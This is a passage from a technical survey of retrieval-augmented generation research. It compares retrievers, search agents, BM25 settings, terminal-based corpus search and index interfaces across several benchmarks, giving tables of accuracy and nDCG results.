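Zhou and Chen ran the most direct test of how much unfamiliar training data hurts a RAG system. They kept Llama 3 8B as the generator, gave it only the top passage from Wikipedia, and varied the retriever. They used DPR and SiDR, a sparse retriever they had developed earlier, each trained separately on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the passage contained the answer string ("found") and the percentage for which the generated text contained it ("answered").

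| Retriever | Training data | Natural Questions: found | Natural Questions: answered | TriviaQA: found | TriviaQA: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Natural Questions | 43.5 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 55.9 |
| DPR | TriviaQA | 32.1 | 32.9 | 55.4 | 61.1 |
| DPR | MS MARCO | 38.9 | 34.9 | 43.7 | 55.2 |
| SiDR | Natural Questions | 49.5 | 42.7 | 47.4 | 59.8 |
| SiDR | TriviaQA | 30.6 | 32.9 | 56.9 | 63.6 |
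| SiDR | MS MARCO | 39.1 | 34.4 | 56.1 | 62.0 |
| Contriever | unlabelled text | 23.6 | 30.9 | 37.2 | 56.6 |
| E5 | several sets, including Natural Questions | 58.0 | 43.2 | 58.7 | 63.2 |

On Natural Questions, DPR found the answer for 11.4 percentage points fewer questions when it was trained on TriviaQA instead of Natural Questions, and the generator's accuracy was 5.6 points lower. With SiDR, the same change in training data lowered retrieval accuracy by 18.9 points and the generator's accuracy by 9.8 points. In both cases, the generator's accuracy fell by about half as much as retrieval accuracy.

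On TriviaQA, training on the other dataset lowered DPR's retrieval score by 16.0 points and answer accuracy by 5.2 points. For SiDR, the drops were 9.5 and 3.8 points. Answer accuracy therefore fell by about a third to two fifths of a point for each point of retrieval lost. The smaller loss is probably because Llama 3 can answer many of the trivia questions without retrieval. With Contriever, the passage contained the answer for only 37.2% of the questions, but Llama 3 answered 56.6% correctly, so it answered at least 19% of the questions correctly without the answer string in the passage.

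Contriever is also the case where a weaker retriever led to better answers. Its passages contained the answer to TriviaQA questions 6.5 points less often than those from the DPR trained on MS MARCO, but the generator did 1.4 points better with them. Checking for the answer string is an imperfect test of whether a passage is useful, since a passage without it can still help the generator recall the answer. But the reversal is small, and across the table better retrieval mostly goes with better answers.

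Zhou and Chen argue that this link does not hold when the task changes, but their evidence is weak. They tested the same retrievers on PubHealth, which asks whether a health claim is true, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They report no retrieval scores for either dataset, so readers cannot tell which retriever was weaker. The choice of retriever made little difference to Llama 3's accuracy, which ranged from 61.1% to 64.7% on PubHealth and from 56.3% to 58.6% on ARC-Challenge.

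Their method for training a retriever on the generator's results, R3, gives a better reason to doubt that one ranking suits every generator. R3 counts a passage as a positive if the passage makes the correct answer probable enough and as a negative otherwise, whether or not a person would call it relevant. After this training, SiDR raised the accuracy of the original Llama 3 by 5.6 points on Natural Questions and 6.0 on PubHealth.

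Zhou and Chen then paired the trained retrievers with three other generators. All three still gained 2.2 to 3.6 points on Natural Questions, but lost 2.0 to 3.4 points on PubHealth. Different generators seem to need much the same passages for factual questions, but the PubHealth retriever had become specialized to the generator it was trained with.

### Why some studies find large gains and others find none

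Successful retrieval helps a lot on RedQA, as we would expect if retrieval failures do a lot of harm. The table shows percentages averaged over the nine retrievers.

| Collection | GPT-5 Mini alone | With retrieval | Gain (points) | All needed facts in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 73.7 | 80.8 | 7.1 | 80.9 |
| Company reports | 42.3 | 55.9 | 13.5 | 42.5 |
| US law | 26.1 | 45.8 | 19.7 | 34.8 |
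| Patents | 25.0 | 58.4 | 33.4 | 60.6 |

Retrieval helped most in the fields where the generator had the least knowledge. GPT-5 Mini had about equally little knowledge of patents and law, but the gain was larger for patents because the retrievers found complete evidence far more often. Better retrieval could therefore still help a lot with legal questions. Cho and Lee suggest that the passages in the specialised collections are so similar that retrievers have trouble distinguishing them, so the retrievers' low score on law need not come from a mismatch with their training data.

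Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, also attribute most of the errors they saw to retrieval. They used MultiHop-RAG, a dataset of questions about 609 news articles. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. An OpenAI embedding model put at least one of the needed facts in its top ten results for 82% of the questions, but all of the needed facts for only 19%.

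They then compared RAG with giving the generator a long text. For each of 50 questions, the text contained every article with needed evidence plus 20 others. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly with the top ten passages and 86% with the long text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 48% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 44% to 78%.

Not all of that gap is due to the retriever. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the retriever had to search all 609 articles, whereas the long text was certain to include the right ones. The model also often answered correctly from incomplete evidence. If the 19% figure holds for the 50 questions, GPT-5 must have correctly answered at least half of the questions with missing facts, even if it made no mistakes on the others.

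A second test was fairer because both methods used the same 11 research papers for each question. The generator received either all the papers or the three best paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the five models scored 0.59 to 0.70 with the full papers and 0.51 to 0.57 with the better of two ways of presenting the paragraphs. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so the smallest difference, 0.05, amounts to about two questions.

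The models also refused to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions when they had only the paragraphs, compared with 13% to 18% when they had the full papers. Many questions identified a paper by its first author or by a few words of its title, which an isolated paragraph doesn't include. Adding the titles and abstracts to the paragraphs raised the scores of four of the five models. This loss comes from chunking and would remain even if the embedding model had been trained on research papers.

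Nourbakhsh and colleagues found almost no benefit from retrieval on ten medical datasets. They tested five open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using four retrieval methods and four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers and a site where doctors answer patients. On the seven datasets with free-text answers, the best average gain for any model was 1.2 points. On the three multiple-choice datasets, the larger models mostly stayed within a few points of their scores without retrieval, and the smaller ones usually did worse with it.

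Differences between the questions help reconcile the two sets of findings. Cho and Lee wrote the RedQA questions from the collections themselves, so the collections always contained the evidence, and GPT-5 Mini could answer only about a quarter of the law and patent questions without retrieval. In the medical study, four of the five models scored 83% to 86% on the multiple-choice questions without retrieval, which left little room for improvement. Many of the free-text questions came from patients, and there may be no PubMed abstract or forum post that answers them.

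One of the medical datasets, BioASQ, consists of questions that experts wrote from PubMed articles. When the models searched PubMed for these, all five improved, by 2.3 to 7.1 points. The 7.1-point gain is the largest on any of the ten datasets, and it occurs where the collection is most likely to contain the answers, although the test has only 80 questions.

The scoring may also have hidden some gains. ROUGE-L, the main measure for free-text answers, counts words that appear in the same order in the model's answer and a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words scores low. Average scores were only 13 to 15 out of 100, with or without retrieval.

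Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is how the models use evidence. They tested this on 100 PubMedQA questions, which are answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". A language model had judged that every retrieval method returned enough information to answer all 100. The researchers then added 20 unrelated documents to the retrieved ones. The table gives accuracy in percent with BM25 as the retriever.

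| Generator | No retrieval | Relevant documents | Plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38 | 35 | 25 |

The same kind of evidence raised accuracy by 25 points for one large model and lowered it by three for another. So $a_{\text{hit}}$ depends heavily on the generator, and better retrieval apparently would not have helped the two Qwen models on this task. But with only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, and the judge may have been too lenient about what counts as enough information.

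The last column is harder to interpret. All five models scored below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, so lost evidence can't be the only problem. Long prompts alone can make small models much less accurate. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83% on multiple-choice questions with one worked example in the prompt and 10% with ten. Prompt length can't explain the result for the two largest models, because extra examples barely affected their scores.

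Retrieval can also make some answers worse even when it helps on average. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared answers with and without retrieval for 3,600 questions from each of three datasets. Retrieval helped on average in all three, but on HotpotQA it lowered answer quality for more than 30% of the questions. They measured quality by automatic comparison with a reference answer, so some of these losses may only reflect different wording.

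A system could avoid such losses by ignoring its search results when they would make the answer worse. Dado and colleagues tried to predict the benefit of retrieval for each question. Statistics about the question's words were poor predictors, with correlations of about 0.1 or less in most settings. A model trained on the question and the retrieved passages usually reached correlations between 0.2 and 0.5. The best method, which compared the generator's answers with and without retrieval, reached 0.45 to 0.89. Using retrieval only when the predicted benefit was positive gave better answers than always using it, but the best predictor requires the system to generate two answers to every question.

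### Do retrieval scores predict answer quality?

Most of the evidence on unfamiliar data consists of retrieval scores such as nDCG@10. If these scores don't track answer quality, we can infer little about RAG from a gap on BEIR. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about this relationship.

Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, studied systems that write reports or long answers. They tested five first-stage retrievers, each with either of two rerankers or with none, and ran the resulting 15 retrieval systems in several RAG pipelines with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored each answer by its *nugget coverage*, the share of important facts (nuggets) that it includes with a suitable citation.

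$\alpha$-nDCG is a version of nDCG that gives less credit for a fact that a higher-ranked document already covers. On 19 requests for reports based on Chinese, Persian and Russian news, the correlation between average $\alpha$-nDCG and average nugget coverage was 0.81 for a pipeline that searched once, 0.49 when the pipeline added two queries of its own, and 0.29 for a pipeline that searched repeatedly to fill gaps. On 55 shorter questions, the correlation for the single-search pipeline was 0.69.

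The correlation with nugget coverage also depended on the retrieval metric. For individual report requests in the single-search pipeline, it was 0.56 for $\alpha$-nDCG but only 0.14 for ordinary nDCG based on relevance labels. A report needs many different facts, so ten relevant documents that repeat the same fact add little. On the shorter questions, the two correlations were closer, at 0.44 and 0.35.

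Much of the 0.81 correlation comes from the weakest retrieval systems. BM25 alone had an $\alpha$-nDCG of 0.35 and a nugget coverage of 0.45, both the lowest of the 15. Among the eleven systems with an $\alpha$-nDCG between 0.59 and 0.72, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.1. The retrieval score was therefore useful for spotting a poor retriever but not for choosing among good ones, although eleven systems in such a narrow range are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

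That helps explain the negative result of Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*. They took 11 retrieval systems from TREC's 2025 RAG track, at most one per team, and had Gemma 3 27B write answers on 18 topics. They fitted a line from retrieval scores to answer scores on 17 topics, then used it to predict the answer scores on the remaining one. None of their 60 linear models predicted better than always guessing the average score.

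The two studies also measure different things. Samuel and colleagues' strongest correlations are for averages over many topics, where much of the noise in single answers cancels out. Ghosh and colleagues predict single answers on a topic not used to fit the line, which is much harder. When they averaged over topics, the rankings of systems by retrieval and by answer quality agreed weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.24. A developer choosing a retriever for a whole system needs the averages, but a system has to predict single answers to decide whether to trust a particular search.

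Ghosh and colleagues had expected a stricter definition of relevance to help. They had GPT-4.1 check whether texts labelled relevant contained evidence for an answer or were just on the same topic. On TREC-COVID, 43.4% of the relevant texts passed. The texts that failed supplied 47.5% of Contriever's score but only 13.6% of SPLADE-v3's, so retrievers with similar scores could return quite different amounts of usable evidence. GPT-4.1 was probably too strict, though, since people who checked a later sample found evidence in most of the passages that GPT-4.1 and two other models had all rejected.

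The stricter labels raised the rank correlation with answer quality from 0.24 to 0.35, an increase that could be due to chance. With the standard prompt, a retriever chosen by the stricter labels led to no better answers than one chosen by the ordinary labels. When the prompt also asked for broader coverage of the evidence, choosing by the stricter labels raised the share of essential facts in the answers by 5.8 points as judged by one language model and 3.2 as judged by another.

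In a final experiment, Ghosh and colleagues kept the retriever fixed and replaced passages that failed the stricter test with lower-ranked ones that passed. As a control, they replaced a matched random selection of passages. With Qwen3-30B as the grader, answers based on the filtered passages scored 2.9 points higher than the control on coverage of essential facts, but Claude Sonnet 5's grades for the same answers showed no difference.

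The change in evidence was small, which may be why the judges disagreed. Two people checked a sample of passages on which the filter and the control made opposite choices. They found evidence in 14 of the 15 passages that only the filter kept, but also in 11 or 12 of the 15 that only the filter removed.

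## Can an agent that searches repeatedly make up for a weak retriever?

A search agent is a language model with a search tool. At each step it reasons, writes a new query or gives its final answer. The results of one search shape the next query, and the final answer can draw on everything the agent has found. The agent therefore gets several chances to find a passage, while a RAG system that searches once with the user's question gets only one. For an agent, $r$ in the accuracy formula for single-search systems becomes the share of questions for which at least one search finds the evidence.

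How much repeated searching helps depends on whether the searches fail independently. If each search had a 10% chance of finding the evidence, ten independent searches would find it $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ of the time. But a retriever that handles an obscure name badly will probably do so in every query that contains the name, so ten searches may be little better than one.

### BrowseComp-Plus: hard questions with a fixed collection

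OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that are very hard to answer with a search engine but have short, easily checked answers. Agents normally answer them by searching the live web, so nobody can tell how much of a score is due to the search engine. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a fixed document collection for these questions in *BrowseComp-Plus* so that they could swap retrievers.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 returned no usable evidence and 137 for which they could not download a page. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported each clue and together were enough to answer the question. This left 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. To add distracting documents, the researchers had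 GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and included pages that Google returned for them. The final collection has 100,195 documents averaging 5,179 words.

Each agent searched with either BM25 or Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Each search gave the agent the first 512 tokens of each of five documents.

| Agent's language model | Accuracy with BM25 (%) | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embed-8B (%) | Searches per question (BM25 / Qwen3) |
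|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7 | 42.9 | 19.5 / 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 11.2 / 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 10.4 / 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 / 0.9 |

Qwen3-Embed-8B helped every agent, and most needed slightly fewer searches with it. The choice of agent mattered more, since GPT-5 with BM25 was 20 points more accurate than GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-Embed-8B.

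GPT-5's searches also made up for much of BM25's weakness. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as a single query, the first 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents with BM25 and 47.7% with Qwen3-Embed-8B. When GPT-5 ran its own searches, it received at most about 116 results per question with BM25, which included 61.7% of the evidence, and at most about 109 with Qwen3-Embed-8B, which included 79.0%. The gap between the retrievers shrank from 43 percentage points to 17 for a similar number of results.

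More searching by the same model did not close the accuracy gap between the weaker retriever, BM25, and the stronger one, Qwen3-Embed-8B. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b made about two searches per question at its lowest reasoning setting and about 25 at its highest. Its accuracy rose from 4.1% to 21.1% with BM25 and from 13.4% to 34.6% with Qwen3-Embed-8B, so the gap grew from 9.3 points to 13.5.

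In an oracle test, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B received all the evidence documents for each question, which human checkers had confirmed were sufficient to answer it. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly, compared with 10.4% at best when it had to search. Missing evidence was therefore the main reason these two models failed. But a perfect retriever would probably not bring GPT-4.1 to 93.5%, because an agent also has to think of the right queries and sort the evidence from other results.

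### BM25 with the wrong length correction

BM25 had done badly in these tests partly because of how two parameters in its formula were set. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* that the original experiments used the common settings $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$ on a collection of whole web pages, which vary enormously in length.

Suppose a page of average length contains a word twice, and a page five times as long contains it ten times. The word makes up the same share of both pages, but with the default settings the long page gets 0.81 of the word's weight and the average page gets 0.69. With $k_1 = 10$ and full length correction ($b = 1$), both pages get 0.17.

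With BM25's default settings, the gpt-oss-20b agent tested by Meng and colleagues answered 25.9% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 44.3% with settings known to work for MS MARCO's long documents ($k_1 = 3.8$, $b = 0.87$), and to 50.6% with $k_1 = 10$ and $b = 1$. Keeping the defaults but indexing only the first 512 tokens of each page gave 51.3%. This may also have helped because the agent sees only those 512 tokens, so it gains little from a match further down the page.

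The same agent scored 42.1% with Qwen3-Embed-8B, so BM25's large deficit on this collection came from its configuration, at least for this agent. The values 10 and 1 came from trying many combinations on the test questions, which makes the 50.6% somewhat optimistic. The 44.3% doesn't have this problem and is still slightly higher than the score with Qwen3-Embed-8B.

They also split the pages into 2.8 million passages of at most 250 words, which makes length correction much less important. The table gives accuracy in percent for two agents, with BM25 at its default settings throughout. GLM-4.7-Flash is an open model with 30 billion parameters.

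| Retriever | Family | gpt-oss-20b: whole pages | gpt-oss-20b: passages | GLM-4.7-Flash: whole pages | GLM-4.7-Flash: passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 25.9 | 57.2 | 19.6 | 44.5 |
| SPLADE-v3 | learned sparse | 47.6 | 51.6 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| ColBERTv2 | late interaction | 48.1 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| RepLLaMA | LLM-based | 36.3 | 40.6 | 33.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | LLM-based | 42.1 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 35.7 |

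On passages, BM25 beat Qwen3-Embed-8B by 15.5 points with one agent and 8.8 with the other. BM25 was the best retriever for gpt-oss-20b but came third for GLM-4.7-Flash, just behind SPLADE-v3 and ColBERTv2. Both agents did worst with the two LLM-based retrievers, although these are by far the largest. Adding a reranker to BM25 raised gpt-oss-20b's score to 68.9%, close to what GPT-5 had scored with Qwen3-Embed-8B.

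These results come from two small agents, so they don't show that GPT-5 would also do better with BM25. Meng and colleagues tried the newer GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Embed-8B, but it hit the 100-step limit on 354 of the 830 questions, and they dropped it because a full run cost \$1,000 to \$2,000. Scores from different papers also may not be directly comparable. The same agent, retriever and collection gave 34.6% in the original study and 42.1% here, apparently because of a newer version of the software that runs the model.

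### Agents write queries that retrievers were not trained on

Meng and colleagues attribute much of BM25's advantage to the form of the agents' queries. For a question about a football match, gpt-oss-20b searched for `"90+7" attendance 61700`, and GLM-4.7-Flash for `"61,888" football match Stockholm Vienna Prague`. People write queries like these for web search engines, where quotation marks indicate an exact match. Three of the four neural retrievers in the table were instead trained on natural-language questions from MS MARCO.

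To test this explanation, they had gpt-oss-20b rewrite each query as a question before retrieval. In one version, the rewriter received only the query. It turned `"61,880" football attendance` into "What is the football attendance number 61,880?", which doesn't reflect the purpose of the search. In the other, it also received the agent's latest reasoning and produced "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?" The table gives the agent's accuracy on passages, in percent.

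| Retriever | Agent's own query | Rewritten from the query alone | Rewritten using the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 41.7 | 40.4 | 45.9 |

Rewriting queries with the agent's reasoning improved both neural retrievers by about four points. SPLADE-v3 then matched BM25, but Qwen3-Embed-8B closed only about a quarter of its gap to BM25. Part of the gain may also come from the reasoning itself, which adds information that the original query lacked.

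Training on natural questions can't be the whole explanation. SPLADE-v3, ColBERTv2 and RepLLaMA were all trained on the same MS MARCO passages, yet with gpt-oss-20b the first two were about 11 points more accurate than RepLLaMA. RepLLaMA is the only one of the three that compresses a text into a single vector, and queries made of exact numbers and names suit retrievers that compare individual words. Qwen3-Embed-8B has the further disadvantage of having been trained on much longer texts, which may be why it gained nothing from the switch to passages.

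### Searching the files directly

An agent can also do without a retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the BrowseComp-Plus documents in a folder and gave the agent a command-line terminal. The agent can use `grep` to list every line that contains a given string and then filter those lines by a second string, or it can open a file and read the text around a match. They call this direct corpus interaction.

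On all 830 questions, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with Qwen3-Embed-8B as its search tool and 80.0% with the terminal. The cost of using the model also fell, from \$1,440 to \$1,016. The search tool was not the only difference, though, because the terminal agent ran in Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant with its own prompts and memory management.

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the terminal agent's advantage did not come mainly from finding more of the relevant documents. For the 176 questions that only the terminal agent answered correctly, they checked which *gold* documents (those containing the final answer) the other agent had retrieved. It had found all of them for 59 questions, some for 83 and none for 34. The other agent had therefore usually found at least one document with the answer, but it had missed at least one for two thirds of these questions,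 so better retrieval could have contributed to many of the terminal agent's wins.

A test with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, gives stronger support. On 100 questions, the terminal agent answered 73% correctly, while the agent using Qwen3-Embed-8B answered 45% correctly. The terminal agent did better even though it came across only 28.0% of the gold documents, compared with 56.7% for the other agent. The two agents found at least one gold document about equally often, for 70 and 74 questions respectively.

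What differed was how narrowly they read. Li, Zhang and colleagues split documents into segments of fixed length and scored the shortest excerpt that an agent saw from each gold document:

$$\text{localization} = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{segments in the excerpt})}{\log(\text{segments in the document})}$$

An excerpt of one segment from a 100-segment document scores 1, and an excerpt of ten segments scores 0.5. The terminal agent averaged 0.48 and the agent with the dense retriever averaged 0.22. The score doesn't measure whether the excerpt contains the answer, and `grep` returns short excerpts by design. The gap between the averages therefore shows a difference in behaviour but doesn't prove that this difference caused the gain.

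Another likely cause is that a terminal agent can always read the rest of a document. In the original BrowseComp-Plus experiments, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when Chen and colleagues let it open full documents instead of showing it only the first 512 tokens.

Direct search became much less effective as the collection grew. Li, Zhang and colleagues added unrelated web pages and retested the Claude agent on 100 questions. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 documents lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points and raised its tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9 per question. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent ran out of allowed calls on 20 questions. A string that matches ten lines in a small collection may match hundreds in a large one, and the agent has to read through them.

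### Keeping the index without the ranking

This weakness comes from scanning raw text, which an inverted index avoids. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces IndexAct, an interface that lets an agent query such an index step by step. When the agent asks for all documents that contain a name, for example, it receives only a count and a label for that set. It can then narrow the set to documents where a second word appears near the name, or combine the set with an earlier one. It requests text only when it needs to read it. BM25 can rank the documents in a set, but the agent chooses the words and their weights.

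The table compares this with other ways of searching, all using GPT-5.4 nano on the 830 questions. RARG, the agent from *A New Role for Relevance*, searches with terminal tools but goes through the documents in an order set by a retriever. It also did well on BRIGHT.

| Search method | Accuracy (%) | Evidence documents seen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5 | 36.5 |
| Dense retriever | 48.2 | 54.4 |
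| Terminal tools | 63.0 | 43.6 |
| RARG | 69.4 | 57.2 |
| IndexAct | 73.5 | 60.7 |

On the full set of questions, the terminal agent also gave better answers than the agent with the dense retriever, even though it saw less of the evidence. IndexAct, which uses no neural retriever, did best on both measures. As the collection grew from 100,000 to 800,000 documents, IndexAct's accuracy on 100 questions stayed between 70% and 74%.

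When IndexAct reported only whether a set was empty, instead of its count, accuracy on 100 questions fell from 74% to 62%, presumably because the agent could no longer tell whether a condition had narrowed its search. The BM25 agent's low score may again be partly due to its configuration, since the agent follows the official BrowseComp-Plus implementation.

The search method mattered much less on simpler questions. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two Wikipedia articles, all eight methods that Kim, Kim and colleagues tested scored between 68.2% and 71.8%.

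### Scientific papers: when the agent makes the retriever's mistakes worse

BM25 also came out ahead in a test on scientific literature. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected roughly 40,000 to 50,000 papers in each of four fields and had GPT-5-mini write 1,200 questions. Half are short-form questions with one paper as the answer. A typical one asks for a conference paper published between 2023 and 2025 that cites two named works and has a certain result in one of its figures. The other half are open-ended requests for background reading, scored by the share of relevant papers found, with the two most relevant counting double.

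Hu and colleagues tested three retrievers with both DR Tulu, an open agent trained for long research tasks, and SearchR1-32B, an older agent. The table shows scores in percent when each search returns five papers.

| Retriever | DR Tulu: short-form | DR Tulu: open-ended | SearchR1-32B: short-form | SearchR1-32B: open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8 | 25.5 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 46.9 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
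| ReasonIR | 38.7 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

With DR Tulu, BM25 outscored gte-Qwen2 by 29 points on short-form questions, but the two scored about the same on open-ended ones. Returning ten papers per search narrowed the short-form lead to 18 points.

Hu and colleagues blame the form of DR Tulu's queries, which are mostly strings of keywords. Their results with a second agent, SearchR1-32B, cast doubt on this as the main cause, because that agent writes its queries in natural language and BM25 still scored twice as high as gte-Qwen2 on short-form questions. The questions probably favour word matching, because they name works that the target paper cites, and those titles should appear word for word in its reference list. Removing this part of the question hurt DR Tulu with BM25 more than removing either of the other two parts. The papers are also long, averaging about 13,000 tokens, and an LLM-based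 retriever has to represent each one with a single vector.

One case from SAGE shows how repeated searching can reinforce an error. The agent was looking for a paper that uses physics-informed heuristics, and ReasonIR returned the wrong papers, which had "physics-informed" in their titles. After reading these results, the agent emphasized the phrase even more in its next queries, and ReasonIR returned more papers of the same kind. The agent avoided this drift when it used BM25 with similar queries. Successive searches are therefore not independent, because a bad result can make the next query worse.

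The agent also sees fewer distinct papers when its searches return overlapping results. On short-form questions, each search added an average of 3.0 new papers with BM25 and 2.0 with ReasonIR.

### Results with stronger agents

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how far an agent compensates for its retriever. This is a different paper from the one on terminal search. It tests the same agent with a weaker and a stronger embedding model on BRIGHT and on ViDoRe v3, a benchmark of business documents in six languages. The agent first receives the results for the original query and then searches for whatever is missing. The scores are nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, with gpt-oss-120b as the agent's language model.

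| Benchmark | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Agent with weaker model | Agent with stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT | 19.6 | 38.3 | 33.9 | 41.3 |
| ViDoRe v3 | 55.8 | 64.4 | 62.4 | 66.4 |

The agent reduced the gap between the embedding models from 18.7 points to 7.4 on BRIGHT, and from 8.5 to 4.0 on ViDoRe v3. But on both benchmarks, the agent with the weaker embedding model still scored below the stronger embedding model without the agent. A better language model can raise scores further. With Claude Opus 4.5 and the stronger embedding model, the agent scored 50.8 on BRIGHT.

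This agent also transferred well between the two benchmarks. INF-X-Retriever led BRIGHT in March 2026 with 63.4 but scored only 51.0 on ViDoRe v3. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave INF-X-Retriever the same embedding model as their agent, it reached 62.3, which is below the 64.4 that the embedding model scored on its own. A pipeline designed for one kind of question can therefore fail out of distribution even when its retriever does not.

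Such agents are slow and expensive. On ViDoRe v3, a search took 107 seconds on average instead of 0.67, and the language model processed about 764,000 tokens per query. For most collections, replacing a weak embedding model with a stronger one is a far cheaper way to get a similar improvement.

In code search, the agent's language model seems to matter more than its search tool. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested an agent that had to find which files in a program needed changing. Across 96 tasks, its rate of editing exactly the right files differed by only about four percentage points between `grep`, a word index, a dense index and a system that chooses between them. On a subset of 30 tasks, the rate ranged from 3% to 30% across different language models and setups. The retrievers did differ in single searches, where BM25 beat dense retrieval on only about a quarter of the queries. The agent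 apparently evened out this difference, although the low success rate also makes gaps harder to detect.

Repeated searching helped little in a test where the right papers don't resemble the query. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced their projects or could have done so. The 894 queries describe the state of a project before its main idea, and systems have to find the papers they named among 191,000. The credited papers were no more similar to the query than related papers the researchers had rejected.

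The best retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, reached a recall@20 of 0.48, while an agent running on GPT-4.1 reached only 0.42. This gap overstates the agent's failure, because the agent searched with a different retriever, Gemini Embedding 2, which scores about 0.44 on its own. The labels also favour Qwen3-Embedding-8B, because Kim, Lee and colleagues used it, along with BM25, to pick the uncited papers that researchers judged. On questions about a project's central problem, where the project had cited nearly all the credited papers, the agent and both retrievers scored 0.37 to 0.38. So the agent did about as well as a single search, at many times the cost.

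With a stronger model, scores rose and the choice of search tool made almost no difference. With GPT-4.1, an agent limited to `grep` had a recall@20 below 0.1. With Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the `grep` agent reached about 0.49 and the agents using an embedding model about 0.50. However, Fable 5.1 may have read the finished papers in training, and an agent that already knows which works a project drew on can find them by title with almost any tool.

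An agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash had a recall@20 of 0.39 on the central questions. When Kim, Lee and colleagues gave it the finished paper's bibliography, which contains 95% of the right answers but doesn't mark them, its recall rose to 0.74 with the same retriever. Letting a GPT-4.1 agent read more than the abstracts changed its recall by at most 0.04. The agents could use the retriever well enough once they knew what to search for, but they had not learned this by searching repeatedly.

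## What helps on a corpus with no training data?

A developer with a new collection usually has no labelled questions for it. Training the retriever on machine-written questions or on BM25's rankings can help, but both take computation for every new collection. It is often easier to leave the retriever as it is and change other parts of the system, or to use a different kind of retriever.

### Which retrievers do well off the shelf?

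*A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) tested 33 retrievers on seven datasets without dataset-specific tuning. NV-Embed-v2, an LLM-based retriever built on Mistral 7B, came first on four: BEIR, the two TREC Deep Learning sets, and LoTTE, which has StackExchange questions on specialist subjects. The LLM-based GritLM led on the two datasets that test whether retrievers follow instructions, and SPLADE-v3 led on MS MARCO.

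The table shows MRR@10 for MS MARCO, nDCG@10 for 14 BEIR datasets, and the share of LoTTE questions with a relevant text in the top five results. All values are multiplied by 100.

| Retriever | Family | MS MARCO | BEIR | LoTTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 18.5 | 42.7 | 47.7 |
| SPLADE-v3 | learned sparse | 40.3 | 50.8 | 70.1 |
| ColBERTv2 | late interaction | 39.7 | 49.0 | 67.5 |
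| DRAGON+ | dense | 38.2 | 48.8 | 67.4 |
| RepLLaMA | LLM-based | 39.9 | 53.4 | 76.2 |
| GTE-large v1.5 | dense | 36.1 | 58.7 | 79.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | LLM-based | 38.9 | 61.2 | 87.6 |

SPLADE-v3 rivals the best retriever, as Velev writes, but only on MS MARCO's passages. On those passages, it beats NV-Embed-v2 on MS MARCO's own questions and trails it by one to three points on the TREC sets. It trails by 10 points on BEIR and by 17.5 on LoTTE.

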